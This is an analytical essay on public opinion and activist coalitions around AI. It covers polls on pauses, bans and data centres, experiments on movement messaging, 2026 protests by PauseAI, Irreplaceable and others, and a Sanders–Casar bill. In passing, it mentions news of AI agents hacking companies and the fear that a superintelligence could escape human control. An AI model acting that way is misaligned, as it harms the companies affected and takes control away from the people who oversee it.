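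The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have backed both policies, although a government could not carry out both at once. In a separate question, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built. The institute first gave participants a short description of the key terms, so their answers may be better informed than the public's usually are, or the description may have influenced them.

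In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and *Time* reported that 60% favored outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

### Why the figures cannot be subtracted

Comparing separate polls does not show how much support the movement would lose by making a broader demand. In April 2026, 59% of adult U.S. citizens told YouGov that AI tools should not be allowed to make realistic images of public figures. In September, 58% of registered voters told Bryson Gillette that they opposed building superintelligence. The one-point difference is not meaningful, because the polls sampled different populations five months apart and asked different questions with different answer options. Even if the pollsters had matched all of that, the two totals would not show how many people support both policies, which a coalition needs to know.

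A small change in a question's subject can also reverse the result. In March, Blue Rose Research asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, and optimists led by 44% to 41%. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, the question was about AI's effects on society, and pessimists led by 51% to 25%. Two months of bad news could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

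A pollster could find out fairly cheaply whether the broader demand attracts more people than it repels. The pollster would randomly give each respondent a petition against frontier training, against generative AI in general, or against both, then compare the share willing to sign each. Asking respondents afterward about the other two petitions would show how much the petitions' supporters overlap.

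### Particular uses of generative AI

Opinion on generative AI varies widely by use. For *AI Usage* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,082 US adult citizens online from April 1 to 5, showing each a random selection of things that publicly available AI tools might do. The survey found that 92% would not allow the tools to generate sexually explicit content of children, and 88% would not allow such content of real adults without their consent. For personalized legal advice, 45% opposed allowing it and 27% were in favor. Slightly more people supported allowing investment advice than opposed it.

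The film questions are the most useful for judging Stop AI's proposed ban on generated images, video, audio and text:

| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the actors | 14% | 71% |
| Making a whole film without human actors or writers | 23% | 57% |
| Writing the script | 33% | 50% |
| Composing the music | 36% | 47% |
| Dubbing into other languages | 55% | 28% |
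| Visual effects | 63% | 22% |
| Translating subtitles | 65% | 22% |

People object most when AI replaces actors and writers, and least when it does technical work. These views are closer to what the actors' and writers' unions have bargained for than to a ban on AI-generated content, which would cover every use in the table. YouGov also asked what filmmakers should find acceptable, and many people disapprove of things they would not make illegal.

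Worry about jobs is also more common than support for a ban on automation. In February, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs. But polling by the magazine The Argument found that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. If workers become more willing to support a ban once AI reaches their own industry, Stop AI's idea of a vote by profession could become more popular.

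Researchers at the University of Maryland's CISSM found that 80% of Americans would require labels on deepfakes that people share publicly, with almost no difference between the parties. Unlike Stop AI's proposal, a labeling law would let people keep making synthetic video. Respondents to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* were stricter about decisions that affect people's lives. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring even if a person made the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole.

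Many people also want less AI in children's lives. In the April YouGov survey, 55% thought it was a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, and 16% thought it was a good idea. About half expected AI to worsen the education of children born this year, while 21% expected it to help. YouGov did not ask about banning AI from schools, but a campaign to limit it there would start with a sympathetic public.

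### Data centers

Data centers attract more opposition than most other parts of the AI industry. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March, found only 49% opposed and 21% in favor. Another 30% were neutral, and some of them would probably oppose a data center if they had to take a side.

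Opposition seems to be growing. Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that views of data centers have worsened since January, although many people remain unsure about them or unfamiliar with them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) also found that few people claim to know a lot about data centers. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have grown more worried about AI's environmental effects over the past year.

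A person can oppose a data center because of electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day. In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with guardrails such as safety rules and worker retraining, which suggests that some of this opposition is negotiable. Data center opponents are a large group of possible allies for a movement that wants a frontier pause, but many of them might drop their opposition if the company promised enough.

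### How much people care, and how many use AI

Most people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast do not vote on the issue. The Argument's analysts discussed what could make it more prominent among voters' concerns, and one feared that it would take a crisis. Another compared AI to abortion, because polls before 2022 did not show how much Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, though people can expect this without caring much about it themselves.

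Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A campaign could therefore appeal to both sides, and a narrow demand might make that easier, but voters who distrust both parties may also do nothing.

A broad ban would affect many people who already use generative AI. In YouGov's April survey, 39% of US adult citizens used AI tools at least weekly and 31% never did. Six in ten of those asked had used AI to look up an answer, and 31% had used it to create or edit images. A frontier pause would leave all these tools available, while a ban on generated text and images would remove nearly all of them. No poll here measures how those users would react, but a campaign for the ban would have to persuade some of them to give up tools they use every week.

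### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present-day harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then measured how much each kind of risk worried participants.

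Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. In every group, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Readers can evidently hold both concerns, so PauseAI need not fear that its warnings will turn the public against artists or workers.

However, Hanna and Bender's complaint was mainly about regulators, and an experiment on ordinary readers cannot test that. The experiment also measured concern soon after people saw a few headlines, and years of campaigning could have a different effect.

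The polling also does not settle which message would recruit the most people. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When it asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Together with the figures on jobs and children, these results suggest that campaigners could start from almost any of these concerns. To rank the appeals, researchers would have to show comparable groups messages about extinction, jobs, child safety and corporate power, and then record who signs a petition, gives money or turns up, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned without being willing to act.

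### Whether a radical group helps the moderates

Stop AI's broader program could help PauseAI by making it look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group alongside a more radical one. The researchers varied the radical group's tactics and agenda separately so they could tell which was responsible for any effect.

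In experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property increased support for the moderate group. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI might help PauseAI by blocking doors, but demanding a ban on generated images would not help. The experiments were about other movements and relied on a single reading, so they give reason to doubt the benefit of a broader demand but do not rule it out.

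Across six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that more extreme protest actions also reduced support for the movements that used them. In the study by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained support because participants could tell it apart from the radical one. Many people may not be able to tell PauseAI and Stop AI apart, because their names and origins are so similar.

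A survey conducted around a real protest gives some evidence that disruptive tactics can increase support for moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, as they report in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Just Stop Oil's main demand, an end to new oil and gas licenses, was fairly modest, so the study provides little evidence about whether making larger demands helps.

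## What happened when the groups campaigned together

In 2026, people with different complaints about AI campaigned together at least five times. None of these campaigns made a ban on AI-generated text and images its main demand, so they are much weaker evidence about broad demands than about broad coalitions.

| Date in 2026 | Campaign | Main demand | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI's London march | Pause frontier AI | 300 people |
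| March | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Keep humans in charge of AI | More than 40 organizations |
| October 20 | Freeze AI Now walkout | Freeze AI development | Events in 50 US cities and campuses |
| November 14 | Edinburgh march | Stop planned data centers | Over 6,000 people |
| December 5 | March Against The Machines, London | Regulation and democratic control of AI | Hundreds of people |

### London in February

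PauseAI held the February march with groups that campaign on present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes count 300 participants and call it the largest AI safety protest to date. PauseAI also says that people who came because of present-day harms ended up supporting its demand for a pause. If so, the march did what Holly Elmore hopes a mixed coalition will do. But this is the organizers' own account, and people can join a march without agreeing with its demands. PauseAI may also have adjusted its message to suit its guests, since one sympathizer complained that its speaker in London never mentioned extinction.

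Da Rui and Fournes see protest mainly as a way to show politicians how many voters care and how seriously. They borrow a test from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought movements impress leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Three hundred people is a small number in a city of about nine million. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, had already agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Allies from other causes can add numbers, but they may weaken unity.

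### A declaration that unions and churches could sign

In March more than 40 organizations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which its website describes as "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". They include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The conservative think tank Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America also endorsed it.

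All of these groups can easily accept the principle of human control. A teacher who wants people to grade essays can support it, and so can someone who expects a superintelligence to take over. If the blog Intelligibberish is right that the text also prohibits superintelligence, an actors' union would give up nothing by accepting that, because studios can copy a performer's face and voice with existing tools.

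No endorser had to give up its own program. SAG-AFTRA could keep bargaining over digital replicas, and PauseAI could keep asking for a halt at GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this arrangement.

An endorsement takes little effort, however, and doesn't commit a group to joining a protest. Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable endorsed the declaration and were partners in the October walkout. PauseAI, ControlAI and SAG-AFTRA are not on the walkout's list of partners.

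### What the walkout wanted to freeze

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched in August 2026, organized the walkout, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Its partners included the climate group Sunrise Movement, the environmental group Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United, and Stop the AI Race. The number of partners grew from 18 to 22 before the walkout.

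Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page combines the fear of extinction with other grievances. It quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. It also accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities.

The demand was vague. KQED reported that protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described a call for "a national freeze on AI development" and more public participation in decisions. Neither description separates frontier systems from small ones. Taken literally, such a freeze would stop a hospital from training a program to read scans. PauseAI would allow that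 training, and few of the marchers can have meant to stop it.

Irreplaceable's permanent program is more precise. The group sums it up as "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" and defines the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks. This demand is narrow, although the other two parts of the program cover jobs, surveillance and the distribution of wealth.

The marchers wanted a freeze "now", but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding rules by January 1, 2030. The group would recruit supporters in 2026, bring together a coalition in 2027 and make AI an election issue in 2028, so that a new president and Congress could act in 2029. That may be a realistic schedule for passing a federal law, but more than three years is a long time to wait if the researchers quoted on the walkout page are right about the danger.

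The organizers' model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, also the subject of Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026). Irreplaceable recalls that a million people filled Central Park in New York on June 12, 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The nuclear campaign had a much more exact demand. It asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and left cuts to existing arsenals for later. PauseAI's proposal would likewise stop new frontier models and leave old ones in use. Neither superpower adopted the freeze. In 1987 they agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, but it is hard to say how much credit the marchers deserve.

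The walkout spread widely, but local reports described small crowds. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) put attendance in the dozens at Purchase College, a public college in New York. If each of the 50 places drew 25 to 100 people, the national total would be 1,250 to 5,000, though a few large rallies could have pushed it higher.

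At these two events, people talked mostly about problems that affected them directly. A student at Purchase feared that AI would take the entry-level coding jobs graduates rely on, and another said classmates could no longer write a basic essay. In San Francisco, signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", although an organizer from Stop the AI Race also spoke. Irreplaceable had brought these concerns together under one slogan, but the people who came may not all have wanted the same law.

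### Edinburgh and London in November

The largest of the five events was a march against AI data centres. Over 6,000 people marched to the Scottish Parliament in Edinburgh on November 14, according to *Thousands march to stop AI data centres* (Stanners, 2026), an article for Friends of the Earth Scotland. More than 80 organizations backed the march, including climate groups, trade unions and anti-poverty charities. Twenty local campaigns against particular sites took part.

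Developers have proposed more than 20 AI data centers in Scotland. Campaigners warn that approving all of them would double Scotland's electricity demand, raise energy bills, and possibly make data centers the country's most polluting sector by 2030. These are worst cases, because developers often propose more than they build. The marchers' complaints have little to do with AGI. A resident of west Edinburgh could oppose the 200-megawatt data center planned for green belt land at Hermiston without an opinion on whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

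A week later, PauseAI held a rally in London. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports that nearly a thousand people, most of them young, demanded international regulation and a pause on the most advanced systems. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also puts attendance at around 1,000 and says that PauseAI called the rally its largest to date. The figure of 300 also reported for a PauseAI protest in London refers to the earlier march.

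PauseAI's crowd had therefore more than tripled since February. The group had grown quickly after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about the race to superintelligence. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign's British branch within days. Its first protest, in 2023, had drawn two people. The new supporters signed up in response to news about extinction and AI agents that hacked companies, so PauseAI did not need a broader demand to reach them. Still, if at least 20,000 people signed up, the November crowd was at most 5% of that number.

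In November, the march against data centers drew six times as many people as the event for a frontier pause, but the two events differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the causes alone. People in Hermiston know which field a developer wants to build on, and the Scottish government can refuse permission under powers it already has. PauseAI is asking for a treaty that governments have not agreed to. Eighty organizations also publicized the Edinburgh march, and their membership lists may explain some of the difference in turnout. A fair comparison would require a march for a frontier pause with the same allies, or a march against data centers in a place where nobody plans to build one.

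Some people at the Edinburgh march were already concerned about more than their own neighborhood. Sarah Finlay, who campaigns against the Hermiston site, told Stanners that a local fight had become "a nationwide movement against US tech billionaires". Her complaint is about power, like those of Merchant and other defenders of the Luddites. Someone with this complaint might support a frontier pause because it would restrain the same companies, but might equally be satisfied with higher taxes or public ownership.

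### The March Against The Machines

The London march of December 5 is a closer comparison with PauseAI's rally, because both set off from around the BBC's headquarters and headed for Downing Street, two weeks apart. Pull The Plug, a British grassroots group, organized the December march with Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement known for blocking roads. Mills reports that hundreds of people marched behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and some carried placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us".

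Pull The Plug's name and the placards sound more hostile to AI than PauseAI does, but the organizers' program is milder in some ways. In its *About Us*, the group says it is neither against technology nor "anti-AI". It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make decisions that the government must carry out. Pull The Plug leaves the question of scope to the assembly, which could ban image generators, pause frontier training or do neither.

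The grievances in Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* include misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, environmental damage, and harm to women, racialized people and trans people. The organizers invited "any and all organisations" concerned about AI, and marchers could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Mills mentions PauseAI only in connection with PauseAI's own rally, which does not show whether its members joined the December march or whether it is on bad terms with Pull The Plug.

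Despite all these reasons to join, the march seems to have drawn a smaller crowd than PauseAI's. The counts are rough, and supporters may not want to march twice in a month. PauseAI had also just gained tens of thousands of supporters. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a longer list of complaints is enough to draw a large crowd. The Edinburgh case suggests that a specific local target may matter more.

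### How stopping data centers would affect frontier training

Opposition to data centers extends well beyond Scotland. In New Mexico on October 27, students walked out of class to stop lawmakers from fast-tracking data centers, which the students say will drain the state's water, power and land. *Power down* (Hendricks, 2026) describes a march to the Albuquerque office of Democratic senator Martin Heinrich, where a sign called him "a sellout". In its petition *Unplug AI with a big data center moratorium*, 198 methods asks for a halt to AI data centers across the United States and says that hundreds of communities are already fighting them. It also calls the Trump administration a "fossil fueled fascist regime", which is a poor way to recruit the many Republicans who oppose data centers near their homes.

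These campaigns could slow frontier training without mentioning it. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and the chips need buildings, cooling and electricity. If a country stopped issuing permits for these buildings, its AI companies would eventually have less computing power than they had planned.

A single refusal would achieve much less. If a developer filled a 200-megawatt site like the one proposed at Hermiston with H100s, the Nvidia chips used to train many of the large models of 2023 and 2024, it could run roughly 140,000 of them, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting cooling and the rest of the server. In training, each chip might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they would pass PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP in about two days, and newer chips would need less time. The developer might use the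 site for something other than training, but a company with one such building anywhere can train a model that PauseAI would forbid.

Existing data centers would remain in use. Their owners could replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. They could also shift capacity from customers to training by raising prices or limiting free accounts. People who use chatbots and image generators every day might then notice a halt in construction before frontier researchers did. A moratorium is less targeted than a pause because it limits the supply of computing power for all generative AI, including models that PauseAI would leave alone.

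Companies could also build elsewhere. If Scotland refused every application, some of the projects would probably go to England, Norway or Texas, and emissions could rise if the new location burned more coal or gas. Sam Gibson, who campaigns against a data center at Chapelcross in southern Scotland, told Stanners that people there do not want one "here or anywhere else", but a council can only block projects in its own area. PauseAI likewise wants China in its treaty because a halt in one country moves the work to another.

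Opponents of data centers and opponents of frontier training can therefore help each other for a while. Their interests diverge if a company offers a town cheap, clean electricity, because a well-run data center can still be used to train a dangerous model.

### The bill in Congress

The narrow demand has reached the US Congress. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. Irreplaceable quotes Sanders as saying on September 3 that it is "irresponsible for society" to let the companies "make these products even more advanced". Like PauseAI, Sanders is objecting to the next generation of models.

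The bill combines demands from several groups. Its ban is permanent, so it is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's and closer to Stop AI's current top demand. Its pause resembles PauseAI's but is easier to lift, because a federal regulator could end it by writing safety rules, even if no one had proved that frontier models are safe. It would also bind only the United States until other countries followed. Sanders's office talks of "AI oligarchs," which suits the unions and climate groups behind the walkout.

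The bill came before the autumn protests, so none of them led to it. Irreplaceable later used it to recruit people, linking to Sanders's announcement from the walkout page. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.
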